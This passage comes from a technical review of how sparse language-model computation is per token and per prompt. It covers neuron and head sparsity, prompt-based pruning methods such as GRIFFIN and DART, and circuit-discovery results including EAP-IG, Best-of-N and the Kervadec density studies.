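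Leaving a head out amounts to zero ablation, so the 80% figure needs the same caution as Oskin's results with that method.

The two-pass test can't save any computation, since the first pass runs everything. To make the model faster, Liu and colleagues trained small predictors that use the residual stream from slightly earlier in the model to choose the heads and neurons for an upcoming block. This is possible because the residual stream changes slowly. After the first layer of OPT-175B, its cosine similarity from one layer to the next is about 0.99. Predictors given only the current token, without its context, were inaccurate. The system using the residual stream generated text more than twice as fast as the best existing software.

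### Neurons that are already zero

The 95% figure for neurons is due in large part to OPT's use of ReLU in its MLP blocks. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, so a neuron with a negative input adds nothing to the residual stream, and removing it for that token has no effect. Most newer models use smoother functions such as SiLU, $z/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z=-1$, SiLU gives −0.27, so the neuron still makes a small contribution.

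In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) measured how often neurons output exactly zero in three models which use different activation functions. The share was 97% in OPT-6.7B, 1% in Falcon 7B and 0% in Llama 7B. They also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch with several activation functions. Performance was very similar each time, but the share of zeros differed greatly. So the number of exact zeros depends much more on the choice of activation function than on how much computation the text requires.

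Replacing the smooth activation function in Falcon 7B with ReLU and training the model on another 30 billion tokens raised the share of zero activations from 1% to 94%, while average accuracy over nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2%. In Llama 7B, the same change produced 62% zeros, and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.1%. The further training changed the weights, so these sparse models are not subnetworks of the originals, but they show that a model can have nearly the same abilities while using far fewer neurons per token.

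### What models without ReLU tolerate

In a current model, researchers have to decide which small activations to treat as zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) uses a rule called top-p. For each token, it keeps the smallest set of neurons whose absolute activations add up to at least a fraction $p$ of the layer's total. If five neurons have activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 10. With $p = 0.8$, the rule keeps the first two, so 60% of the neurons are off.

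They apply the same $p$ in every layer, lower it step by step, and record the accuracy. Critical sparsity is the highest share of neurons that can be off while the model retains at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives this share in per cent, averaged over nine tasks:

| Model | Pretrained | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50 | 50 |
| Gemma3-4B | 59 | 63 |
| Gemma3-12B | 69 | 79 |
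| Gemma3-27B | 74 | 84 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 44 | 45 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 50 | 58 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 52 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 69 |

A token therefore needs at most about a quarter to a half of the neurons in most of these models, compared with about a twentieth in OPT-175B. Larger models generally tolerate more sparsity, although the Qwen figures don't rise steadily with size. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which already runs only 8 of its 128 experts per token in each layer, the experts were about as sparse as ordinary models.

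Szatkowski and colleagues regard their numbers as a lower bound on the sparsity, because a rule fitted to each layer might remove more. Top-p also selects neurons only by the size of their activations and ignores the length and direction of the vectors they multiply. However, keeping 99% of the accuracy is a lenient requirement, because some answers can change from right to wrong as long as nearly as many change the other way. Most of the nine tasks also only require choosing among a few options. Critical sparsity varied considerably between tasks. Tasks on which the model was more accurate tended to tolerate more sparsity, but there was no clear trend.

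Removing more than the critical share does serious damage. In *DART-ing Through the Drift*, Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) removed 70% of the neurons from LLaMA3.1-8B, well above the 52% in the table. They compared the predictors from *Deja Vu* with their own method, DART, which selects neurons by their activations on the text so far. On HellaSwag, where guessing scores about 25%, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 64.6% with DART and to 26.7% with the predictors. On MMLU, it fell from 66.6% to 34.1% with DART and to 25.2% with the predictors. Sparsity alone doesn't explain the predictors' collapse, since a good set of neurons may exist that they fail to pick. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the collapse to the predictors' assumption that the vector changes little between layers, which doesn't always hold.

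There is much less evidence about heads in current models. Szatkowski and colleagues leave attention out of their study. Tyagi and colleagues expect heads to be less sparse than in OPT because many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys (the vectors a head compares with the current token) and values (the vectors it then averages). Shared keys make the heads in a group attend to similar tokens, so fewer heads should be idle. They infer this from the design rather than measuring it. *Polar Sparsity* (2025) nevertheless skips heads rather than neurons in LLaMA models, because the pattern of active heads stayed more consistent when many inputs ran together. The 80% figure for OPT needs a new test before it can be applied to newer models.

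### From one token to a whole passage

Liu and colleagues describe their test as one selection per input example, but they state both percentages "for a given token". Szatkowski and colleagues also choose a new set of neurons for every token. A prompt has many tokens, and the sets add up. If token $t$ uses the neurons in $S_t$, then a passage of $T$ tokens uses

$$U_T = S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_T$$

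which can only grow as the text gets longer. How fast it grows depends on how much the tokens have in common. If each token in OPT-6.7B drew its 3% of neurons at random, the share still unused after 150 tokens would be $0.97^{150}$, or about 1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about 50% were unused. The tokens of a passage evidently share many of their neurons, but together they still use about 17 times as many as one token does.

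In a ReLU model, $U_T$ is always sufficient for the passage, because it leaves out only neurons that were zero throughout. Half the neurons of OPT-6.7B therefore reproduce its output exactly on a typical 150-token passage. This isn't guaranteed in a model without exact zeros, because combining two sets that each suffice for one token may produce a set that doesn't suffice, just as adding components to the toy network from the first section could make the output wrong.

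Several prompts together need more neurons than one prompt does, even in a model that doesn't use ReLU. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this in one middle layer of Llama-2-7B, with the error in the layer's output held fixed. About 60% of the neurons could be off for a single input, but only about 38% could be off when four inputs had to share the same set of active neurons.

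*Polar Sparsity* simulated a batch of 10,000 samples and found that even the early layers, which had stayed fairly sparse in smaller batches, used nearly every neuron. In this respect the networks resemble model A from the first section more than model B, because nearly every neuron matters for some input.

The size of the set also varies from token to token. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) studied a language model trained with a penalty on active neurons and found that many more neurons were active at the very start of a text, with the number declining exponentially afterwards. Words that carried a lot of information, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated more neurons than average. A single percentage for "a token" therefore averages over quite different cases. A model trained without the penalty might distribute its active neurons differently.

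### Fixing the neurons after reading the prompt

Because the neurons used by different tokens overlap, one set chosen from the prompt might work for the whole answer. Dong, Chen and Chi (2024) tested this with a method called GRIFFIN in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*. They had noticed that the neurons with the largest activations tend to be the same for all tokens in a text, even in models without ReLU, and named this flocking.

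GRIFFIN first runs the full model on the prompt. Let $z_{ij}$ be the activation of neuron $j$ at token $i$ in some layer, and $\lVert z_i \rVert$ the length of the whole activation vector at that token. Each neuron's score is

$$s_j = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{z_{ij}}{\lVert z_i\rVert}\right)^2}$$

Dividing by the length stops a few tokens with large activations from deciding the result. The method generates the answer using all the attention heads but only the highest-scoring half of the neurons in every layer.

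Accuracy on question-answering tasks changed little. Llama 2 7B went from 57.2% to 57.1% on HellaSwag and from 77.7% to 73.2% on BoolQ, its largest loss on the six tasks. But GRIFFIN removes neurons only during generation, and answering a multiple-choice question requires no generated text, so Dong and colleagues treated the last token of each input as the generated part. These results therefore show the effect of using half the neurons for one token, after the model used all of them for every earlier token.

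Summaries are a harder test because the reduced model has to generate every token of the answer. They also allow a direct comparison between neurons chosen for one prompt and neurons chosen for many. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on XSum, a set of news articles to summarise in one sentence each. ROUGE-1 reflects how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Every reduced model keeps 50% of its neurons during generation.

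| How the neurons were chosen | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| From the prompt itself | 24.8 | 25.9 |
| From 4 prompts together | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| From 16 prompts together | 23.8 | 24.4 |
| From the whole dataset | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| From one worked example | 21.1 | 19.8 |

This is good evidence that the best neurons differ between prompts, even within one narrow task. The score falls steadily as more prompts share a set, and it is lowest when the neurons come from a different article. The results also suggest that a set for the whole task has some use. In Llama, the dataset's set loses 3.9 points and the prompt's own set loses 2.4, so choosing neurons for each prompt avoids less than half of the loss, compared with about three quarters in Gemma.

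Flocking can occur without a stable topic. Dong and colleagues scrambled the words in a text, and then tried tokens drawn at random. The same neurons still stayed active from token to token, perhaps even more consistently than in normal text. However, the earlier text does influence which neurons are active. *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains* (2025) replaced the first 512 tokens of one text with the opening of another, and the activation pattern moved towards that of the second text.

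### When the answer moves on

A set of neurons chosen using the prompt works less well as the answer gets longer. Dong and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia text, treating the first part as the prompt and the rest as the answer. The perplexity gap between GRIFFIN and the full model widened with a longer answer and narrowed with a longer prompt.

Tyagi and colleagues call the problem knowledge drift. A neuron that was nearly inactive while the model read the prompt may become important when the answer moves to a new subject. In one example, a dialogue between several experts, they compared the last layer's attention output with its average over the text used to choose the neurons. In the full model, the similarity dropped sharply between tokens 425 and 475, as the subject changed. In the pruned model, it stayed above 0.6 and the text became incoherent. They conclude that the attention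 blocks were shifting towards the new subject, but the MLP blocks lacked the neurons needed for it.

DART watches for such drops and selects the neurons again when several occur close together. To test it, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 500 prompts that called for answers across several fields. The prompts averaged 35 tokens and the answers ran to as many as 500, and half the neurons were off. The scores below compare each answer with the full model's own, where 1 would be a perfect match:

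| Measure | Neurons fixed after the prompt | Neurons selected again |
|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Shared phrases (BLEU) | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Similarity of meaning (embeddings) | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Share of the content covered | 0.77 | 0.89 |

This is close to a worst case for a fixed set of neurons because the prompts are short and the subject changes. DART needed only about 100 new selections per 100,000 tokens when summarising long documents, so a set can remain adequate for a long time if the subject changes slowly. Even with new selections, the wording differed a good deal from the full model's, partly because each changed token affects the ones after it.

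The same dependence helps to explain why pruned models, like the shortened ones in the previous section, can pass multiple-choice tests and fail at writing. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, removed eight attention blocks or eight MLP blocks from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same ones for every prompt:

| Task | Full model | 8 attention blocks removed | 8 MLP blocks removed |
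|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of 5 tasks | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Generation, average of 5 tasks | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

Part of their explanation is the softmax function. Removing a layer barely changed the direction of the logit vector but changed the probabilities a lot. Suppose two tokens have logits of 10 and 9, and pruning makes both 9.5. The two logit vectors still have a cosine similarity above 0.998, but the first token's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.50. Such changes affect a single choice among a few options less than they affect sampling from the whole vocabulary.

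Errors also build up over a long answer. If a pruned model had a 99% chance of choosing an acceptable token each time, and the errors were independent, a 200-token answer would be error-free only 13% of the time. He et al. studied static pruning of whole blocks, so their numbers don't apply to neurons chosen for a prompt, but errors should build up in the same way in both cases.

Pruning can also make a model's output longer. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before answering lost accuracy on a general-knowledge test more sharply than the ordinary version. With more neurons off, the reasoning version wrote longer texts and reached the output limit.

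### A model trained to work with a part of its neurons

Much smaller sets of neurons can suffice for a whole answer if the model has been trained to work with them. In *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) add a predictor, a language model with 302 million parameters, that scores every neuron in the main model based on the prompt. The highest-scoring neurons in each layer stay on for the entire answer. Switching a neuron off removes one column of the MLP block's first matrix and the matching row of the second. The method keeps all the attention heads and reduces a model with 6, 9 or 12 billion parameters to 3 billion.

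Hou and colleagues train the predictor and the main model together in two stages. In the first, they cut ordinary text into chunks. The predictor reads one chunk and selects neurons, and the main model predicts the next chunk using only those neurons. In the second, they use several million examples of instructions and answers.

The table compares the 9-billion-parameter version with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, and with a model of the same size that they made by static pruning and then trained to imitate a 12-billion-parameter model:

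| Task | Ordinary 3B | Static pruning to 3B | 9B cut to 3B for each prompt | Ordinary 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, average of 3 tasks | 34.3 | 37.7 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| GSM8K | 69.3 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.8 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| MMLU | 61.8 | 62.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Planning the use of software tools | 25.2 | 17.5 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 69.8 | 69.1 | 67.0 | 74.3 |

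The pruned model beats the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model by nearly eight points on coding, five on MATH and three on GSM8K, although the ordinary model was pretrained on more tokens (9 trillion against 5 trillion). On several tasks the pruned model comes close to the ordinary model three times its size.

This is considerably weaker evidence about ordinary pretrained models than GRIFFIN. Training changed the main model's weights while the masks were in use, so it may have created the specialization that the predictor relies on. The results also compare accuracy and don't show whether the reduced model gives the same answers as the same network with all its neurons on. They show that a network can learn to answer a prompt with a third of its parameters, but not that networks do so without such training.

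Hou and colleagues also compared the masks for different prompts in the model they cut from 6 to 3 billion parameters. They measured overlap as the share of active parameters that two masks have in common. The masks were very similar for all prompts in the first layer but depended on the subject in later layers. Masks for university computer science questions overlapped most with those for programming instructions, and masks for mathematics, physics and GSM8K had a lot in common, while those for history and law were clearly different. Prompts on the same subject got very similar masks, while the masks for a mixed collection of general instructions overlapped less.

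If related prompts get nearly the same mask, the predictor may work about as well without the prompt itself. Hou and colleagues tested this by giving it only a short description of the task, such as an instruction to write Python code that passes the tests, and using the resulting mask for every question in the dataset. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the coding average fell from 42.0 to 40.6 and the MATH score rose from 36.7 to 36.8. In the 12-billion-parameter model, both scores rose slightly. Tailoring the neurons to the individual prompt therefore seems to add little in this trained model beyond matching them to the kind of task.

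## How many connections one prompt needs

A prompt might need most of a model's attention heads but few of the connections between them. A connection, which most papers call an edge, is the output of one component as one later component reads it from the residual stream. Removing a connection has a direct effect only on that later component's input.

The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP block. A head in layer $l$, counting from 0, can read the embedding and the 13 components in each earlier layer, which makes $1+13l$ sources. It reads them through three separate inputs, one each for the query (the vector that a head compares with the keys), the keys and the values. An MLP block has a single input but also reads the 12 heads in its own layer. The final output reads all 157 sources. Adding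 these up gives the total that Wu and Barez report:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{l=0}^{11} 12\cdot 3\,(1+13l)}_{\text{into heads}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{l=0}^{11}(13+13l)}_{\text{into MLP blocks}} \;+\; \underbrace{157}_{\text{into the output}} = 31{,}320+1{,}014+157 = 32{,}491$$

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model used in most of the experiments, has 528 heads and MLP blocks but 386,713 connections. A tiny percentage of its connections can therefore involve every head and MLP block.

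### Scoring every connection on one question

Wu and Barez use the name query circuit for the connections that produce the answer to a single prompt. Finding one by trial removal is slow. ACDC, the method that tests connections one by one, took about five hours on an A100 processor for one indirect-object sentence in GPT-2 Large. They therefore estimate the scores with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), a method by Hanna and colleagues (2024) that took less than ten seconds on the same task. It works as follows:

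1. Run the model on the question and on a corrupted copy. Record what each connection carries in the two runs, $e$ and $e'$.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, $z$ and $z'$, in $m$ steps from nearly all corrupted to all original.
3. For each blend, compute the gradient of the performance measure $L$ with respect to each connection.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by the difference between the two recorded values:

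$$a_e = (e-e')\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_e L\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)$$

5. Keep the $N$ connections with the highest scores. All the others carry their values from the corrupted prompt.

Averaging the gradients helps detect large effects that a single gradient, taken at a flat point, would miss. Wu and Barez use 20 steps. On multiple-choice questions, $L$ is the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the wrong ones.

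On single questions the method did badly. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's connections, or 3%, it recovered less than half of the model's performance on the average indirect-object sentence. A single circuit built from the whole dataset recovered about 65%. Questions from the astronomy part of MMLU were much harder. The circuits needed about 100,000 connections, 25.9% of Llama's total, before they did better than connections chosen at random. Raising the number of steps to 1,000 did not help. (The project page, *query circuit*, puts this threshold at about 50%, which in the paper is roughly the share that EAP-IG needs to reach a much higher score.)

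An astronomy question would depend on at least a quarter of the model's connections if EAP-IG found the best circuits, but there are independent reasons to distrust its rankings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that the circuits it finds can vary greatly in structure and depend on the search settings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that the circuits change when the prompts are resampled or reworded. A circuit that is faithful on average can also be much less faithful on individual prompts.

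### Choosing the best of ten circuits

Wu and Barez make use of the sensitivity to wording. In one indirect-object example, EAP-IG found no small faithful circuit from the sentence itself, but did find some when it scored the connections on other versions of the sentence. Those circuits then worked on the original. Wu and Barez think that the scores separate important connections from trivial ones only roughly, so small changes in score decide whether the top $N$ happen to work together. They compare this to a lottery in which each wording is a ticket. Their method, Best-of-N sampling, buys several:

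1. Write other versions of the prompt, nine in most cases.
2. Run EAP-IG on the original and on each version, which gives ten lists of scores.
3. Build a circuit of the chosen size from each list.
4. Run all ten circuits on the original prompt and keep the most faithful one.

The other versions are not always paraphrases in the ordinary sense. The experiments covered these tasks:

| Task | Prompts | Other versions | Connections kept |
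|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | 1,000 | Other sentences from the dataset | 50 to 2,000 (0.2% to 6%) |
| Addition | 500 | The same numbers in another order | 500 to 50,000 (0.1% to 13%) |
| Multiplication | 500 | The same numbers in another order | 500 to 50,000 (0.1% to 13%) |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,172 | Rewordings by GPT-4o | 500 to 300,000 (0.1% to 78%) |
| MMLU, nine subjects | 1,595 | Rewordings by GPT-4o | 500 to 300,000 (0.1% to 78%) |

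A sum of two numbers has only one other order, so the search there chooses between two circuits.

On MMLU, Best-of-N needed 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the model, to reach an average NDF of 0.6. EAP-IG on the question alone needed about 200,000, or 51.7%. Best-of-N also beat ordinary EAP-IG on the indirect-object task, both kinds of arithmetic and ARC. Averaging the scores over all ten versions did no better than using the original alone, perhaps because averaging lowers the scores of connections that matter only for the original wording. Each extra version helped less than the one before.

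Most of the 25.9% for astronomy was therefore due to the search, and the true minimum may be well below 1.3%. The results are similar but weaker in a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 1.59 million connections. Best-of-N reached an average NDF of 0.4 with 5,000 connections (0.3%), while EAP-IG alone did not reach that level with 300,000.

### What it means to recover 60 percent

NDF compares the circuit's error with the difference that the corruption makes to the full model. A score of 0.6 means the error is 40% of that difference. Suppose the full model puts the correct option 3 logits above the average wrong one, but only 1 logit above it when the question is missing. The difference is 2, so a circuit scores 0.6 if its error is 0.8, which means its lead is either 2.2 or 3.8.

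The circuit in this example still favours the right option, but another circuit with an NDF of 0.6 might not. If the lead is 0.3 with the question and −0.7 without it, a circuit with that score could have a lead of −0.1. The score therefore does not mean that the circuit gives the model's answer on 60% of questions or matches 60% of the probability. The score is also an average, so it can combine near-perfect circuits for some questions with useless ones for others. Random circuits already average 0.1 to 0.2.

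The circuit also gets the four options from the corrupted prompt, so its 5,000 connections only have to add the effect of the question. Those connections could still involve nearly every head and MLP block, since spreading them evenly would give each of the 528 about nine incoming connections. The result is good evidence that few connections carry the effect of the question, but little evidence of how many heads or MLP blocks the model could do without.

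Picking the best of ten circuits by their score on one prompt inflates that score, so random circuits should be selected the same way for a fair comparison. Wu and Barez drew ten random circuits and kept the best. On the astronomy questions, the best random circuit stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections, so selection alone can't explain a score of 0.6 at 5,000 connections. Adding random noise to the original scores, or swapping some connections at random, worked better than drawing random circuits but not as well as rewording the prompt. A stricter check would score the chosen circuit on another rewording that wasn't used to select it.

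Their test of necessity is less informative. They removed the circuit from the full model and ran the rest, which scored close to random. But the rest scored equally badly when the removed circuit came from a method that produced unfaithful circuits. Removing thousands of high-scoring connections apparently breaks the model whether or not those connections are sufficient.

The winning circuit is also one of many possible circuits. On the indirect-object task, circuits from different versions of a prompt had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.3. Jaccard similarity is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For circuits of equal size, 0.3 means that a little under half of each circuit's connections are also in the other.

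### From dense to sparse in four months

All of these circuits explain a single token, such as an option letter or a name, in a prompt built to have a clear right answer. Researchers at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona instead measured how many connections a model needs to predict the next token of ordinary text. Their two papers reached opposite conclusions. In January 2026, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues concluded in *Sparse or Dense?* that language models generally compute densely. In May, in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec and colleagues reported "pervasive sparsity".

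Both papers use a finer unit than Wu and Barez do. An attention connection is what one head moves from one token to another. An MLP connection is what one MLP block adds at one token, and a residual connection is the vector at one token as it passes unchanged through a block. Removing an attention connection takes its contribution out of the residual stream for every later component. Removed connections carry zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt, so the surviving subnetwork has to produce the whole prediction by itself.

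The January search adapts information flow routes, a method by Ferrando and Voita (2024) that works backwards from the output:

1. Run the full model once and record the vector that each connection carries.
2. Start at the final vector of the last token. Keep each incoming connection whose vector has a size above a threshold. (Size here is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.)
3. Go back to the point where each kept connection started and apply the same test to the connections that lead into it.
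4. When nothing more passes the test, set all the other connections to zero, run the model, and measure the total variation distance from its normal output.

Ferrando and Voita scored connections by how far they moved a vector towards its final value. Kervadec and colleagues scored them by size instead, because the original score predicted faithfulness poorly.

Lower thresholds give larger subnetworks. Across 15 thresholds and 13 models, the distance fell roughly in a straight line as the subnetworks grew, with no sudden drop at small sizes. In OLMo2-7B, a threshold that kept about 30% of the connections was enough for the most likely token and, at best, the top 20% of the probability mass.

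Kervadec and colleagues also gave each prompt a density, the area under the curve of distance against size. A density near 0 means that a few connections suffice, and a density near 1 means that the prediction stays wrong until nearly all connections are restored. Most prompts fell in the middle, but some were far from it. For example, a fragment about the use of mathematics in social and economic analysis had a density of 0.8.

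For the May paper, the group changed the score and the search. Each connection's size is now a share of everything that enters the same point in the graph:

$$\mathcal I(e) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf v_e\rVert_1}{\sum_{e'\to v}\lVert \mathbf v_{e'}\rVert_1}$$

Here $\mathbf v_e$ is the vector that connection $e$ carries into the point $v$, and the sum runs over all connections into $v$. The search, called best-first, keeps a list of the connections within reach of the current subnetwork and adds the highest-scoring one to it. This brings new connections within reach, and the search repeats the step until it uses up a fixed budget.

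The distance now fell sharply as the subnetwork grew from 0.01% to 1% of the connections, and slowly after that. About 0.1% of the connections was enough to recover the top 1% of the probability mass, which means recovering the most likely token, since its probability is nearly always above 1%. With 1% of the connections, the subnetwork recovered the top 40% to 60% of the mass. Recovering more took about ten times as many connections.

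### What changed between the two papers

| | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Text | Wikipedia fragments of about 20 words | Wikipedia fragments of about 40 words |
| Score of a connection | Size | Size as a share of all that enters the same point |
| Search | Everything within reach above a threshold | Best within reach, up to a budget |
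| Subnetworks per prompt | 15 | 26, from 0.001% to 80% of the connections |
| Removed connections | Set to zero | Set to zero |
| Distance | Total variation | Total variation |
| Size reported for the top token | About 30%, in OLMo2-7B | About 0.1% |

Best-first search, the new search rule, takes every connection it can reach through scores above a threshold before it takes any below that threshold. With the same scores, it would therefore find every subnetwork that the threshold method finds and add only those of sizes in between.

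The new score matters more because it changes how the connections are ranked. Suppose, in an invented example, that an early connection has size 2 and everything entering the same point adds up to 5, while a late connection has size 4 and the total at its point is 200. The late connection ranks first by size, but the early one ranks first by share of the total, with 40% against 2%. The vectors in the residual stream usually grow with depth, so a single size threshold for the whole network probably admitted many late connections before the early ones that the prediction depended on. The May results fit this explanation, since 80% of the connections in Qwen3-14B's 0.1% subnetwork were in the early and early-middle layers.

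Longer fragments also lower the percentages. When a text doubles in length, the number of attention connections roughly quadruples, so if the number needed for the prediction only doubles, the percentage halves. This could explain a factor of two, but the two figures for the top token differ by a factor of 300. Part of the remaining difference may come from the thresholds, since 30% recovered the top token but a smaller percentage might have too.

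The rest of the disagreement is about how to describe the results. The January paper examines how much of the graph a model needs to preserve its whole output distribution, and by that standard the May subnetworks are not small either. The May paper gives size in powers of ten, which makes the early gains prominent. On a linear scale, the steep part would take up the first hundredth of the axis, and the slow improvement after it would fill the rest. The result can be called sparse if the subnetwork only has to preserve the most likely token, but dense if it has to match the exact probabilities.

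However, the May result replaces the earlier result on the subnetwork size needed for the top token. Each search gives only an upper bound, so a sufficient subnetwork with 0.1% of the connections shows that the model does not need 30%. Neither paper shows that the full distribution requires a dense subnetwork, because a better search might find a smaller one, as Best-of-N did for multiple-choice questions.

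The 0.1% figure comes from a top-token test under zero ablation. Oskin's results make that combination suspect, because zeroing nearly everything also removes the contributions that oppose the predicted token. Kervadec and colleagues got similar results when they removed attention connections before the softmax, so that the remaining attention weights grew to compensate. They left replacement with average values to later work because it is technically difficult with such small units.

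### What a tenth of a percent contains

The percentage also depends on the types of connection in the graph. In the example from Kervadec and colleagues, with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and a prompt of 100 tokens, over 99% of the 5,022,103 connections are attention connections. By contrast, in the 0.1% subnetwork of Qwen3-14B, about 50% of the connections are attention, 20% are MLP and 30% are residual.

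Applying these shares to the example graph shows how much of each kind a 0.1% subnetwork would keep. This is an illustration, since the shares and the graph come from different models.

| Kind of connection | Full graph | 0.1% subnetwork | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (one head, from one token to another) | 5,012,800 | 2,511 | 0.05% |
| MLP (one block, at one token) | 3,101 | 1,004 | 32% |
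| Residual (one vector passing a block) | 6,202 | 1,507 | 24% |
| Total | 5,022,103 | 5,022 | 0.1% |

The full graph has 3,101 MLP connections instead of $32\times100=3{,}200$ because only the final token matters in the last layer. The subnetwork would keep nearly a third of them, and each one includes all the neurons in an MLP block. If two thirds of the model's parameters are in its MLP blocks, as in OPT-175B, the MLP operations it keeps make up about a fifth of the model's arithmetic on the prompt. A subnetwork with one in a thousand of the connections can therefore involve about 200 times that share of the computation.

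The share depends on text length. For 50 tokens, which is closer to the length of the fragments in the study, the same calculation gives about a sixth of the MLP operations. With longer prompts, the share would rise above a third if the percentages stayed the same, because the number of attention connections grows faster with length than everything else.

The comparison is even less favourable to a claim of sparsity at 1% of the connections. The example subnetwork would then have 50,221 connections, enough for all 9,303 MLP and residual connections plus about 41,000 attention connections. So the subnetwork that recovers half of the probability mass could, in principle, run every MLP block on every token. Kervadec and colleagues observe that attention makes up a growing share of the subnetwork beyond this size, and suggest that attention plays a key role in refining the prediction. That may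 well be true, but attention's share would grow anyway, because almost no other connections are left to add.

The evidence is firmest for attention, where the most likely next token seems to depend on a few thousand of the five million possible transfers between tokens. The random baseline in the May paper adds residual and MLP connections first and then attention connections at random. It does worse than the search at every size, which helps confirm that the choice of transfers matters.

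### The core that prompts share

Kervadec and colleagues call the 0.1% subnetwork the minimal core and describe it as stable across inputs. To compare prompts of different lengths, they ignored the tokens and listed which heads, MLP blocks and residual steps each subnetwork used. In Qwen3-14B, the most frequent 20% of these components accounted for 80% of the connections in the 0.1% subnetworks.

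They then compared the components used by random pairs of prompts. The average Jaccard similarity was about 0.5, which means that two prompts using equally many components would share two thirds of them. To test whether chance could explain this overlap, they compared it with the overlap expected from a random model. The real overlap was about 20 standard deviations above the random average.

Some of this overlap comes from how the graph is built. Each connection spans only one attention or MLP block, so every path from the embedding to the output must pass through every layer. Residual connections are the obvious route, and any two prompts are likely to share many of them, whatever their content. The overlap between attention heads alone would be a better measure of whether prompts use the same parts of the model, which bears directly on modularity.

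The core also differs from both smaller and larger subnetworks in how its connections are distributed across layers. Below 0.01% of the connections, a subnetwork lies almost entirely in the final layers, because the search starts there and reaches its size limit before it gets further back. As the subnetwork grows, the early layers' share rises quickly and peaks at about 0.1%, after which the later layers' share increases again. The peak agrees with the experiments on whole layers, in which removing the first few did the most damage. The late layers are still in use at 0.1%, since every path goes through them.

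### Uncertain predictions and rare words

Both papers found that some prompts need more connections than others, and that prompts that need more in one model tend to need more in another. The average rank correlation between the densities in two models was 0.48 in the January paper and 0.52 in the May paper, where it ranged from 0.26 to 0.71. So the ranking depends partly on the text, not just on the model.

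One influence is how uncertain the model is. Its uncertainty can be measured by the entropy of the output distribution,

$$H = -\sum_t P(t)\ln P(t)$$

which is 0 when a single token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The correlation between entropy and density was positive in every model, but small. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.28 in January and from 0.04 to 0.37 in May, with an average of 0.22. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation between prompts.

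Word frequency had a somewhat stronger link to density. In the May paper, density was lower when the model's top prediction was a common token, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. The January paper measured density while models continued 660 openings from fiction, news and Wikipedia by 30 tokens each. Rarer words again came with higher density in all five models tested. In three of them, density also fell as the text got longer, perhaps because more context makes the next word easier to predict. The links with entropy and word frequency appeared under both scoring methods, so they are more robust than the overall conclusion about whether the models are dense or sparse.

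The number of connections a prompt needs may not measure how hard the model works on it. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that very sparse subnetworks encode little more than shallow statistics such as word frequency. In that case, a subnetwork that always predicts common words would do well whenever the full model predicts one. The low density would show that a default guess was close to the full model's prediction, even if the full model used more computation to reach it.

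Entropy raises a similar problem. If the full model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, a subnetwork only has to match that one probability to bring the total variation distance close to zero, but it has to match a hundred if the probability is spread over a hundred plausible words. The May paper describes density as an area computed over the logarithm of size, but its printed formula uses size itself. Under that formula, nine tenths of the range lies above 10% of the connections, so the density mostly reflects how hard it is to reproduce the last details of the distribution.

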